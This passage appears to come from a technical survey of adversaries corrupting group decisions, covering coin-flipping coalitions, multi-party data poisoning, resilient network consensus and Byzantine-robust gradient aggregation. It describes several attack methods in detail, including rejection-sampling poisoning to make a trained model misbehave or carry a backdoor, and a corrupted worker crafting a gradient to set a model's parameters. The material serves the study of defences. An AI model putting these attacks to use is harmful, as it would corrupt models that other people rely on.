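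The adversary can build a coalition by applying the theorem repeatedly. Suppose that changing a vote from 0 to 1 never changes the result from 1 to 0. Any rule can be converted into one of this kind without increasing any coalition's influence. The adversary corrupts the most influential agent and fixes its vote at 1, which raises the chance of a 1 by half that agent's influence. It then repeats this with the remaining agents. After a multiple of n/log n steps, the result is almost certain to be 1. Fixing votes at 0 instead produces a coalition of similar size for the other result.

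So the adversary can steer the decision toward either result, but only if it corrupts the right agents. In the tribes example, 690 corrupted agents raise the chance of a 0 to 98% when they are spread across many tribes, but to only 53% when they fill 69 whole tribes.

Miklós Ajtai and Nathan Linial found a rule that comes close to this limit in both directions. As Ivanov and Viola describe it, the rule divides the same agents into tribes in many different ways, and the result is 1 only if every division contains a unanimous tribe. A coalition that fills a tribe in one division is scattered across many tribes in the others, so it can't easily force a 1. To force a 0, it need only leave one division without a unanimous tribe, but the number of unanimous tribes in each division is normally proportional to log n. A coalition of n/(log n)² agents can spoil only about one tribe in every log n,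 which removes about one unanimous tribe from a division on average. The chance of a 0 therefore changes little if the coalition's size is a small enough multiple of n/(log n)².

Ajtai and Linial used random choice to prove that suitable divisions exist, but they gave no efficient way to construct them. *Explicit resilient functions matching Ajtai-Linial* (2015) gave one. The rule withstands n/(log n)² corrupted agents, while n/log n can defeat any rule, and nobody has closed the gap between the two. The rule beats majorities of threes only in very large groups. For a million agents, n^0.63 (majorities of threes) is about 6,100 and n/(log n)² (this rule) is about 5,200, ignoring constant factors.

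An adversary can need fewer agents to make a result nearly certain than to guarantee it. For any balanced rule, some coalition of half the agents can always obtain a 1. Benny Chor conjectured in 1989 that a smaller fixed share would leave a chance of failure that shrinks exponentially as the group grows. Bourgain and colleagues disproved this by finding, for any fixed share below one half, balanced rules under which every coalition of that size fails with probability at least 1/n^C, where n is the number of agents and C is a constant. They also found rules under which a 1 is extremely rare and remains so even when the adversary controls almost half the agents. Forcing a rare result can therefore be much harder than steering a balanced rule.

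### Longer messages and the 2026 theorem

The argument for one-bit messages fails when agents can broadcast longer values. *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani, 2026) illustrates this with a rule in which each of n agents picks a whole number from 0 to n − 1, and the result is 1 if nobody picks 0. With 1,000 honest agents, the result is 1 about 37% of the time. A single corrupted agent can force a 0 by picking 0, but forcing a 1 is very hard because any honest agent may pick 0 by chance. Corrupting 100 of the 1,000 agents raises the chance of a 1 to 41%, and corrupting 500 raises it to 61%.

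Every agent has a large influence under this rule, because it can decide the result whenever none of the others picks 0. But almost all of this influence is toward 0, so an adversary who wants a 1 gains very little by corrupting even the most influential agent, and corrupting more agents the same way doesn't help much.

Mathematicians missed this at first. In 1992, Kahn, Kalai and Linial, with Jean Bourgain and Yitzhak Katznelson, extended the theorem about a single influential agent to messages of any length. They stated that applying the theorem repeatedly gave the result about coalitions. Ehud Friedgut recounts in *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem* (2026) that, as a first-year graduate student preparing to present the paper to a seminar, he realised that an example in the same paper refuted this statement. In 2004 he published the conjecture that a small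 coalition can always force at least one of the two outcomes.

Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved in September 2026 that for any rule, any message length and any fixed chance of failure ε, some coalition of O(n/√(log n)) agents can force one of the two results with probability at least 1 − ε. The O means "at most a constant times", and here the constant depends only on ε.

The proof first pushes the result toward 0. As before, it is enough to consider rules under which raising an agent's value never changes the result from 1 to 0. As long as some agent can raise the chance of a 0 by at least δ = c√(log n)/n, where c is a small constant, the adversary corrupts that agent and fixes its value at the minimum. A probability can't exceed 1, so the adversary corrupts at most 1/δ agents this way, which is a constant multiple of n/√(log n). If the chance of a 0 reaches 1 − ε, the agents corrupted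 so far form the required coalition.

If the process stops before then, every remaining agent has an influence toward 0 of less than δ, so their total influence toward 0 is at most nδ = c√(log n). Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani show that when this total is τ, a coalition of exp(Cτ²) agents can force a 1, where C depends only on ε. Here that is at most √n agents if c is small enough. To prove this, they encode each long message as many bits that are rarely 1, and apply a 2012 theorem by Hamed Hatami about rules with low total influence. The adversary doesn't need the agents it corrupted earlier, because releasing them from the minimum value can only help it get a 1.

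Friedgut soon improved the bound to O(n/(ε log n)), with a shorter proof that ChatGPT-6 Astra wrote after he suggested which tools to try. In the proof, each agent has a small probability ρ of broadcasting the lowest or highest possible value instead of its random one. These extreme values are all low at first and gradually switch to high. The chance of a 1 rises by at most 1 in total during the switch, so at some point it rises slowly enough that the total influence of all the agents is at most 1/ρ. An older theorem of Friedgut's then gives a coalition of at most exp(A/(ρε)) agents, for some constant A, that can force one of the results.

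This coalition works only while some other agents broadcast extreme values. The adversary therefore corrupts up to 2ρn more agents and has them broadcast whichever extreme favours the result it wants. If ρ is 2A/(ε log n), the first coalition has at most √n members and the second has at most 4An/(ε log n).

The new bound matches the one for one-bit messages, but it gives the adversary less control, because the rule determines which result a small coalition can force. A designer who fears one result more than the other can use this. For example, if a result of 1 launches some action and the rule gives 1 only when nobody picks 0, one corrupted agent can prevent the launch, but even a coalition of half the group can't reliably cause it.

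### What more rounds buy

With several rounds of messages, a group can withstand a much larger coalition. For example, it can elect a leader by elimination and let the leader flip the coin. In a protocol by Uriel Feige, each agent picks one of several bins at random, and only the agents in the bin with the fewest members go on to the next round. Suppose 600 honest and 400 corrupted agents choose among ten bins. Each bin gets about 60 honest agents. The corrupted agents choose last, but if they crowd into one bin, it is no longer the smallest. The smallest bin can hold at most 100 agents, so at most about 40 of them can be corrupted, and the corrupted share stays at about 40% or falls.

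In *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip*, Haitner and Karidi-Heller (2020) credit Ravi Boppana and Babu Narayanan with a protocol that withstands any fixed share of corrupted agents below one half. No protocol can withstand half or more, however many rounds it uses.

The number of rounds needed to withstand a coalition making up a fixed share of the group grows very slowly with the group's size. *Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping, Leader Election, and Random Selection* (Chattopadhyay, Ringach and colleagues, 2025) proves that if agents send one bit per round for k rounds, a coalition of O(n/log⁽ᵏ⁾ n) can force one of the results with 99% probability. Here log⁽ᵏ⁾ is the logarithm taken k times, so the bound for two rounds is n/log log n. To withstand a fixed share of the group, such a protocol therefore needs log* n rounds, give or take a constant, where log*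 n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to reach 1 or less. With base-2 logarithms, log* n is 4 for a group of 65,536 and at most 5 for any group that could exist. The best known protocols use about this many rounds, with longer messages in the early ones.

A protocol withstands a coalition in this sense if the coalition can't make either result almost certain, though it may still bias the result. For example, if the elected leader is corrupted 40% of the time, the adversary gets the bit it wants about 70% of the time, because a corrupted leader always chooses that bit and an honest leader's coin flip produces it half the time.

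### Corrupting agents during the run

Electing a leader does not help against an adversary who can wait for the election and then corrupt the winner. Haitner and Karidi-Heller proved that in every protocol, with any number of rounds and any message length, an adversary who picks its agents during the run can force one of the possible results by corrupting about √n of them, ignoring powers of log n. Ben-Or and Linial had already shown that majority voting withstands about that many corruptions, so extra rounds add almost no protection over a simple vote against such an adversary.

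In Haitner and Karidi-Heller's attack, the adversary tracks the probability that the outcome will be 1 if everyone behaves honestly from then on. The more the next message could change this probability, the more likely the adversary is to corrupt its sender. After corrupting a sender, the adversary only biases the message toward the result it wants, rather than sending the most extreme value available. This keeps the run similar to an honest one, which makes it possible to analyse the attack over many rounds.

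The theorem describes very large groups. In the simplest case, the expected number of corrupted agents is at most √n(1 + 1/ε³), where ε is the chance of failure. For a 10% chance of failure, this bound is about 1,000√n, which is more than the whole group unless it has over a million members. The adversary also can't always choose the result, because some rules protect one result, as in the example with whole numbers. Haitner and Karidi-Heller report, as work in progress, that an adversary who can read a message before deciding whether to corrupt its sender can force either result with about √n agents.

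### Training a model with many parties

Training a model on data from many parties can be treated as a collective coin flip. The data each party sends depends partly on chance, and the outcome is 1 if the final model has a given property, such as misclassifying a particular image, and 0 otherwise. One outcome is usually much more likely than the other.

*Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2019) uses this connection to prove that an adversary can make a bad property of the trained model more likely in any learning process. If honest training would produce a model with that property with probability μ, an adversary who controls k of the m parties, and can poison a fraction p of the data from each of those k, can raise the probability to about μ^(1 − pk/m).

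The number p, between 0 and 1, limits how far a corrupted party may depart from honest behaviour. At each turn, the party can change the probability of any event involving its message by at most p from its honest value. If p is 1, the party can send anything. If p is 0.1, it can in effect replace its honest message one time in ten.

Suppose 100 hospitals train a model together, and honest training would give a model that misreads a certain scan with probability 1%. The theorem guarantees the adversary the following chances.

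| Corrupted hospitals | p | Chance that the model misreads the scan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 3.2% |
| 50 | 1 | 10% |
| 85 | 1 | 50% |

The attack works by rejection sampling. When a corrupted party is due to send data, the adversary draws a message from the honest distribution and simulates the rest of the training. If the simulated model has the bad property, the party sends the message. Otherwise the adversary draws again. An honest party could have sent any of these messages, and their labels are correct if the honest data have correct labels, so a filter that looks for impossible or mislabelled data won't catch the attack.

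The formula comes from comparing this with an attack by all m parties. If they all used rejection sampling with p = 1, the model would always have the bad property, and each sequence of messages leading to it would be 1/μ times as likely as before. This factor is a product of contributions from the m parties, and those from a random set of k parties multiply to (1/μ)^(k/m) on average, using the geometric mean. Multiplying by the original probability μ gives μ^(1 − k/m). Because the proof averages over random sets of parties, the adversary doesn't need especially well-placed ones, unlike under tribes.

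The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The adversary chooses its parties before training starts.
- It can draw samples from the honest parties' data distributions, and it knows how the messages so far have affected the shared model.
- The messages determine the final model, or the adversary can see any other randomness that goes into it.
- Honest training already produces the bad property with a probability that isn't negligible.

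Mahloujifar and colleagues defend giving the adversary this much knowledge by analogy with cryptography, where designers assume that an attacker has everything that might leak. They also prove that the attack takes polynomial time, but it could still require a lot of computation. If μ is 1%, the adversary needs about 100 simulated training runs on average to choose the first message.

When p is 1, no theorem that covers every process can guarantee the adversary a higher probability of success than μ^(1 − f/n). Under the rule in which nobody may pick 0, a coalition of f agents obtains a 1 with exactly this probability, (1 − 1/n)^(n − f). Particular learning algorithms may be much easier to attack, and Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for specific learners achieve more. The difference between those attacks and the general guarantee is greatest for behaviour that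 honest training would almost never produce, such as a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only on certain inputs. If μ is one in a trillion, control of half the parties guarantees the adversary only a one-in-a-million chance. The theorem therefore gives little idea of how many parties an adversary needs to plant a backdoor.

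## Averaging over a network: how connections change the threshold

In many systems, no agent receives messages from the whole group, so none can count all the votes or take the group's median. A sensor in a field or a robot in a swarm, for example, may receive messages only from those nearby. Such agents can still reach a common value if each repeatedly adjusts its own value toward the average of those it receives.

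The statistician Morris DeGroot published the standard model of this process in 1974. Each agent holds a number and at every step replaces it with a weighted average of its own number and its neighbours' numbers. If x(t) is the list of all the numbers at step t, then

x(t+1) = Wx(t)

where W is a table of weights. The entry in row i and column j is the weight that agent i gives to agent j, and each row adds up to 1.

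Suppose agents A, B, C and D stand in a line, and each hears only from those next to it. B, C and D are honest, start at 20 and give equal weight to their own number and each number they hear. The adversary controls A and keeps it at 50. A's row of W is (1, 0, 0, 0), and B's is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0).

| Step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 50 | 33.3 | 23.3 | 20 |
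| 10 | 50 | 42.3 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| 50 | 50 | 49.7 | 49.5 | 49.4 |

All three honest agents converge to 50, and they would converge to any other value A held. A single committed agent can therefore steer a connected network of any size, though a larger network may take longer to follow. A needs no information to do this, whereas the agent that reported 320 degrees had to know the sum of the honest reports. Only a rival committed agent can prevent A from steering the whole group. If D stays at 20 forever, B settles at 40 and C at 30, and the group never agrees.

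### Dropping the most extreme neighbours

LeBlanc and colleagues analysed a filter for this problem called W-MSR, short for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. The designer picks a number F, the number of corrupted agents that the filter should withstand. At each step, an honest agent does the following:

1. It sorts the values it has received from its neighbours.
2. Of the values above its own, it drops the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It treats the values below its own in the same way.
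3. It takes a weighted average of its own value and those that remain.

With F = 1, suppose an agent at 20 receives 18, 19, 21, 23 and 50. It drops 18 and 50 and moves to 20.75. In the line of four, B drops A's 50, so the honest agents stay at 20.

If no honest agent has more than F corrupted neighbours, the filter keeps every honest agent within the range of the honest starting values. If a corrupted value above an agent's own passes the filter, the agent must have dropped F other values at least as high. At most F − 1 of those came from other corrupted neighbours, so at least one honest neighbour has a value at least as high. The same argument applies to values below the agent's own.

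This protection holds in every network, but whether the honest agents ever agree depends on the topology, because the filter also throws away honest values.

### A highly connected network that never agrees

The connectivity of a network is the smallest number of agents whose removal breaks it into separate pieces. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) describes a network with very high connectivity in which the filter fails. The network has two groups of 50 agents. Each agent hears from everyone in its own group and from exactly one partner in the other group, which gives the network a connectivity of 50.

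Suppose the first group starts at 20 and the second at 30, with F = 1 and no corrupted agents. Each agent in the first group receives 20 from the other 49 agents in its group and 30 from its partner. It drops the 30 as the most extreme value and stays at 20. Each agent in the second group likewise drops the 20 and stays at 30. The network has 50 links between the groups, but no agent has more than one of them, so every agent discards the only value it receives from the other group.

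LeBlanc and colleagues therefore replaced connectivity with a property they call robustness:

- A set of agents is r-reachable if at least one member has r or more neighbours outside the set.
- A network is r-robust if, in every pair of non-empty sets with no members in common, at least one set is r-reachable.
- A network is (r, s)-robust if, in every such pair, all members of one set have at least r neighbours outside it, or at least s members of the two sets combined have at least r neighbours outside their own set.

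The two sets represent the agents with the highest and lowest values. For the gap to close, an agent in one of the sets must receive values from more than F agents outside it, so that at least one outside value remains after filtering. The number s matters because the adversary may control the agents that have enough outside neighbours. LeBlanc and colleagues give a 3-robust example with F = 2, in which only one agent in each half has three neighbours in the other half. If the adversary corrupts those two agents and holds their values constant, the halves never agree.

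The table shows the conditions under which W-MSR brings the honest agents to agreement from any starting values. As before, "malicious" agents send all their neighbours the same value.

| Corrupted agents | Sufficient condition | Necessary condition |
|---|---|---|
| Up to F malicious agents in total | (F+1, F+1)-robust | the same |
| Up to F malicious agents among any honest agent's neighbours | (2F+1)-robust | (F+1)-robust |
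| Up to F Byzantine agents, in total or per neighbourhood | the network of honest agents alone is (F+1)-robust | the same |

In the second row, a network can meet the necessary condition without meeting the sufficient one, but the sufficient condition cannot be relaxed in general. For every F, LeBlanc and colleagues constructed a 2F-robust network in which the filter fails. A limit of F corrupted agents per neighbourhood can also allow far more than F in the whole network if they are spread out.

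For a complete network of 100 agents, where everyone hears from everyone, these conditions give the familiar limits of 49 malicious agents or 33 Byzantine ones. Such a network is 50-robust, the most that 100 agents can achieve. In sparser networks, the limit depends on the number of neighbours. In an (F+1, F+1)-robust network, every agent has at least 2F neighbours, so if some agents have only 20, the guarantee covers at most ten malicious agents, even in a network of a million.

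Zhang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network is r-robust is coNP-complete for any r of 2 or more, so an efficient method that works for all networks is unlikely to exist. Building a robust network is easier than checking one. LeBlanc and colleagues showed that an (r, s)-robust network stays (r, s)-robust if each new member listens to at least r + s − 1 existing members.

Networks with random links are usually safe too. Zhang and colleagues found that when every possible link among n agents exists with the same probability, the network becomes r-robust at the same density at which it becomes r-connected, about ln n + (r − 1) ln ln n neighbours per agent. For 1,000 agents and r = 3, that is about 11 neighbours. Networks made up of a few tight communities with few links between them are more vulnerable. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* has since applied r-robustness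 to groups of language model agents.

### How many agents it takes to beat the filter

An adversary who breaks the robustness condition can keep the honest agents from agreeing, but can steer them to a value outside the honest range only if some honest agent has at least F + 1 corrupted neighbours. If F + 1 corrupted neighbours report 50, the agent can drop only F of them, so it moves toward 50. This then helps pull its own neighbours toward 50.

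Zhang and colleagues relate robustness to a simple model of contagion, in which an agent becomes infected once r of its neighbours are. If an infection starting from the committed agents would eventually reach everyone when r is F + 1, the honest agents all converge to the committed agents' value, whatever it is. In a complete network, F + 1 committed agents are always enough to cause this.

Sparse links between groups can limit this kind of attack. In the two groups of 50 with F = 1, two committed agents in the first group steer its other 48 members, because each of the 48 hears from both. Members of the second group ignore the committed agents, because each has only one neighbour in the first group.

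Designers sometimes want a network to follow leaders to a value outside the range of its members' starting values. *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values* (2018) gives conditions under which a network running W-MSR will do this.

### Relaying messages instead of averaging

Agents that relay each other's messages can make much better use of the links between the two groups. Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved that a sparse network can reach Byzantine agreement despite f corrupted agents exactly when f is below the one-third limit and less than half the network's connectivity. The connectivity is then at least 2f + 1, so an honest agent can send a message to any other along 2f + 1 routes that share no intermediate agents. At most f of these routes contain a corrupted agent, so the recipient can believe the version that arrives by a majority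 of the routes.

By this standard, the two groups of 50 can withstand 24 Byzantine agents, while W-MSR cannot bring them to agreement with F = 1. But relaying requires agents to know the network's layout and handle many more messages. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) describes the stronger demands on the network as the tradeoff for a rule that is easy to compute.

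A cleverer averaging rule would not remove that requirement. In *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012) considered every rule in which an agent's next value depends only on its current value and the values it has just received. They found a condition on the network that is necessary for any such rule to work and sufficient for a simple trimming rule much like W-MSR.

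To test a network, set aside up to f agents as possibly corrupted, and divide the rest into a left group, a right group and a centre, which may be empty. At least one of these must hold for every such division:

- Some agent on the left has at least f + 1 incoming links from the centre and the right.
- Some agent on the right has at least f + 1 incoming links from the centre and the left.

Suppose both fail. Let the left start at 10, the right at 30 and the centre in between, and let the corrupted agents send 5 to the left and 35 to the right. An agent on the left receives at most f values above 10 and at most f below it. If the high values are false, the honest values it received are all 10 or less, so it must not rise. If the low values are false, it must not fall. It can't tell which are false, so it stays at 10. The right stays at 30 for the same reason, and both groups begin the next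 step with the same values.

The condition implies that n must exceed 3f and that every agent needs at least 2f + 1 incoming links. With no limit on message delays, this kind of rule requires n to exceed 5f and every agent to have at least 3f + 1 incoming links.

Vaidya and colleagues point out that hypercubes fail the test. A ten-dimensional hypercube has 1,024 agents with ten neighbours each, and its connectivity is 10, so agents that relay messages can withstand four corrupted ones. But cutting the hypercube in half along one dimension leaves each agent with only one neighbour in the other half, so averaging can't withstand even one corrupted agent.

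Another of their examples, the core network, passes the test with few links. Its 2f + 1 central agents hear from everyone, and everyone else needs to hear only from them. With f = 3, seven central agents protect a network of 1,000 against any three corrupted agents. However, an adversary who controls four of the seven can steer the whole network to any number, because each honest agent drops at most three of the four identical high or low values they send. If the adversary can choose which agents to corrupt, the threshold is therefore 0.4% of the network.

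### What the adversary can still do inside the honest range

When the filter works, the honest agents agree on a value within the range of their starting values. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 agents with F = 1 and made the agent with the most neighbours the adversary. It pulled the others out of their starting range under plain averaging, but could not do so under W-MSR. LeBlanc and colleagues add that it could still have brought the group to any value within that range, 0 to 1, by holding that value from the start.

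A lone committed agent doesn't always bring the honest agents to its value, because they all drop that value once they are all on the same side of it. Suppose five agents all hear each other, F is 1, and the four honest ones start at 18, 19, 21 and 22. If the corrupted agent always reports 20, the others settle at 20. Always reporting 22 raises the result to only about 20.8, and always reporting 50 raises it to about 20.7.

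The size of the shift depends on how much the honest agents disagree. If they had started ten times further apart, at 0, 10, 30 and 40, the same tactic would have moved the result from 20 to about 27.8. The result would not have moved at all if they had all started at 20.

*Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) notes that no resilient algorithm can guarantee the true average of the honest values. A corrupted agent can start from a false value and then follow every rule, so it looks exactly like an honest agent with an unusual measurement.

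### Agreeing on several numbers at once

Agents often need to agree on a list of numbers, or vector, such as a position in space or the parameters of a model. Applying a rule for single numbers to each entry separately gives weaker protection. *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013) gives an example with three honest agents, whose vectors are (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). Each vector is a set of probabilities that adds up to 1. With one corrupted agent, the group may agree on (1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Each entry is within the range of the honest agents' values, but the total is only 1/2, so the result isn't a valid set of probabilities.

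The natural requirement is that the result lie in the convex hull of the honest vectors, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. This region includes every weighted average of the honest vectors but not (1/6, 1/6, 1/6).

Meeting this requirement takes more honest agents as the vectors get longer. Suppose four agents propose points in three-dimensional space that form the corners of a triangular pyramid. If one agent is corrupted, the result must lie on the face formed by the other three points. Since any of the four could be the corrupted one, the result would have to lie on all four faces, and no point does. Four agents can therefore withstand one corrupted agent when agreeing on a single number, but agreeing on a vector of three numbers takes a fifth agent.

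Vaidya and Garg proved that, when message delays have a known limit, agents can agree on vectors of d numbers if and only if n is at least both 3f + 1 and (d + 1)f + 1. The agents first use a Byzantine broadcast protocol so that they all have the same list of n vectors. They then pick a point that lies in the convex hull of every possible selection of n − f vectors, since at least one selection must contain only honest agents' vectors. Such a point exists because Helge Tverberg proved that (d + 1)f + 1 points can always be divided into f + 1 groups whose convex hulls share a point. Removing any f vectors leaves at least one group intact, so the shared point is still in the convex hull of the remaining vectors.

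If delays can be arbitrarily long, even approximate agreement requires at least (d + 2)f + 1 agents. Hammurabi Mendes and Maurice Herlihy also published work on this problem in 2013, and *Byzantine Approximate Agreement on Graphs* (2019) credits Mendes and colleagues with the same limit. The table applies both limits to a group of 100.

| Numbers in each vector | Corrupted agents tolerated, known delay limit | Corrupted agents tolerated, no delay limit |
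|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 33 | 24 |
| 3 | 24 | 19 |
| 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 99 | 0 | 0 |

These limits assume that every agent can message every other agent. *Iterative Byzantine Vector Consensus in Incomplete Graphs* (2013) extends the analysis to sparser networks, but its necessary conditions match its sufficient conditions only when d is 1.

Weakening the requirement can remove the dependence on d. *Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement* (Dotan, Stern and Zohar, 2022) restores the one-third limit when agents can check whether a proposed vector is acceptable. Corrupted agents may then pull the result toward any vector that passes the check.

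### Training a model without a server

Machines can train a model together without a central server. Each machine keeps its own copy of the model, improves it a little using its own data, sends it to its neighbours and averages the copies it receives. A model with a million parameters is a vector of a million numbers, so keeping the result in the convex hull of the honest machines' models despite a single corrupted machine would take more than a million machines. Researchers therefore usually require only that the honest machines' models end up close, on average, to the honest mean.

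He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, found that filters can reduce accuracy here even when every machine is honest. They used two tightly connected groups of machines, joined by a single link, to train models to recognise handwritten digits. One group had only images of the digits 0 to 4, and the other had only 5 to 9. Models trained with three existing defences reached just 50% accuracy, because machines in each group discarded the other group's models as outliers, much as W-MSR does in the two groups of 50.

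Their alternative, ClippedGossip, shortens large differences between models instead of discarding them. If a neighbour's model is further than a set distance from a machine's own, the machine moves toward it as though it were only that distance away. This limits a corrupted neighbour's influence while still letting information through from the other group.

The guarantee for ClippedGossip requires δ to be at most a constant times γ². Here δ is the largest share of any honest machine's averaging weight that goes to corrupted neighbours, and γ is the spectral gap of the honest machines' network, a number between 0 and 1. Each round of ordinary averaging among honest machines reduces their distance from the mean by at least a fraction γ, so a bottleneck in the network makes γ small. When He and colleagues added one random link between their two groups, γ rose from 0.0154 to 0.0286. Since the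 limit on δ is proportional to γ², this raises the tolerable share of corrupted weight by a factor of about 3.4.

This condition depends on the weight of the corrupted machines' links, not on the corrupted fraction f/n. He and colleagues also proved that one corrupted machine can defeat any algorithm in a network with a bad enough bottleneck. Suppose every machine in group A holds 0, and A has one link to group B and one to a corrupted machine. In the first case, B also holds 0, and the corrupted machine imitates a group just like B that holds 1. In the second, B holds 1, and the corrupted machine imitates a group that holds 0. In both cases, A appears to be linked to one group holding 0 and another holding 1. But the honest average is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so any estimate A computes is off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

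Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) derived a sharper limit in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, using the algebraic connectivity μ of the honest network, another measure of how hard the network is to cut in two. μ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the matrix with each honest machine's number of honest neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each link. With all links weighted equally, b is the largest number of corrupted neighbours that any honest machine has. If 2b is at least μ, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on every network with those values of μ and b. Their practical algorithm succeeds whenever 4b is less than μ. It clips the largest differences to the size of the 2b-th largest.

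If h honest machines all hear each other, μ equals h. The general limit is then one third of all machines, and the practical algorithm withstands just under one fifth. For the two groups of 50, μ is 2, and it would be the same for groups of any larger size. The limit therefore rules out a general guarantee with even one corrupted neighbour. The same is true of hypercubes of any size. Particular networks may tolerate more corrupted neighbours than this limit, since the theorem shows only that some network with the same μ and b fails.

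Gaucher and colleagues also criticise He and colleagues' earlier guarantee for ClippedGossip. It applies to a version that chooses its clipping distance using information about which neighbours are honest, which a real machine wouldn't have. The guarantee's condition also becomes much stricter in large, sparse networks.

We can learn little from these results about steering a network to a chosen model. The attacks designed specifically for these networks try to split the honest machines. Gaucher and colleagues' attack finds the network's weakest cut and pushes the models on either side apart. Both analyses bound how far corrupted machines can move the honest mean in one round, and the bound shrinks to zero as the honest models converge. Over many rounds the shifts can add up, and a small shift might be enough to plant a particular behaviour.

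*Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) observes that earlier work typically treated the adversary's choice of positions as a secondary experimental detail. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) explains that limits based on the number of corrupted neighbours are useful if corrupted machines are scattered at random, but an adversary that picks the positions may place all its machines around one honest machine. A designer therefore has to assume that every corrupted machine could be a neighbour of the same honest one. The method proposed in that paper avoids fixed neighbourhoods by having machines fetch models from randomly chosen peers, and it also copes with an adversary whose machines change from round to round.

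*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) places much weaker conditions on the network than earlier methods. It allows just under half of all machines to be corrupted and requires only that the honest ones form a connected network. The bottleneck example of He and colleagues meets both conditions, so topology alone can't make the method work. The method tries to identify corrupted machines statistically, which can succeed only if honest data have some regularity that the adversary cannot imitate.

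## Averaging gradients in a training cluster: from one worker to almost half

Machines that train a model without a server have to filter their neighbours' contributions separately. Most training clusters have a server, which combines everything itself. A model is a long list of numbers called parameters, and a loss function measures how badly the model does on the training data. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. To lower the loss, the n machines, called workers, and the server repeat three steps:

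1. The server sends the current parameters x to every worker.
2. Each honest worker computes the gradient on its own data, usually on a small random batch, and sends it back.
3. The server combines the gradients V₁, …, Vₙ with an aggregation rule F and replaces x with x − γF(V₁, …, Vₙ), where the learning rate γ sets the size of the step.

Every worker receives the same parameters from a server that researchers usually assume to be honest, so corrupted workers can't split the honest ones into groups with different parameters. The one-third limit for Byzantine agreement therefore doesn't apply. But the standard aggregation rule is the mean, which gives a single corrupted worker complete control over the result.

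### One worker chooses the model

Suppose a model has two parameters, currently (1, 4), and the learning rate γ is 0.1. Four honest workers send the gradients (2, 1), (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 0), which add up to (8, 4). An adversary controls the fifth worker and wants the parameters to become (1.3, 3.5). The mean gradient must then be (−3, 5), because (1, 4) − 0.1 × (−3, 5) = (1.3, 3.5). So the corrupted worker sends 5 × (−3, 5) − (8, 4) = (−23, 21).

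Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this works for any fixed weighted sum. Let the rule be F = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, where no weight is zero, and let U be any vector the adversary likes. If worker n is corrupted and sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁)/λₙ

then the other workers' terms cancel and F equals U. Giving the worker a smaller weight only makes it send a larger vector.

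The adversary can behave honestly until the last round and then choose the final parameters. It needs to know the learning rate and to know, or have a good estimate of, the sum of the other workers' gradients.

### Rules that limit outliers

A vector like (−23, 21) stands out among the honest gradients, so the server could instead adopt the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two corrupted workers can defeat this rule. Suppose seven honest workers all send 0 and the adversary wants the result b. One corrupted worker sends 8b and the other sends b. The mean of the nine values is then b, and the value nearest the mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server adopts b.

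Several rules avoid this weakness:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the n values for each parameter separately.
- The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the n vectors. It doesn't square the distances, so a remote vector pulls on it no harder than a near one.
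- Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, gives each vector a score: the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 vectors nearest to it. It then outputs the vector with the lowest score.
- MultiKrum averages the m vectors with the lowest scores.

In the example with nine workers, Krum scores each vector by the sum of its squared distances to its five nearest neighbours. Each honest vector scores 0 and the corrupted vector b scores 5b², so Krum outputs 0.

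The two medians and the trimmed mean tolerate any f below n/2, or 49 corrupted workers out of 100. Krum's original proof requires 2f + 2 < n, which allows 48. No rule can tolerate half, for the same reason as with the temperature reports.

### Damage grows before the limit

Tolerating 49 corrupted workers means only that the error stays finite. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a way to measure its size. Take any n vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any set S of n − f of them, and let x̄ be the mean of the vectors in S. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, whatever the vectors and the set,

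‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (the average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over S)

The set S stands for the honest workers. The condition must hold for every S because the server doesn't know who is honest. The left side is the squared error, and the right side is κ times the variance of the honest gradients, so the error is at most √κ times their standard deviation.

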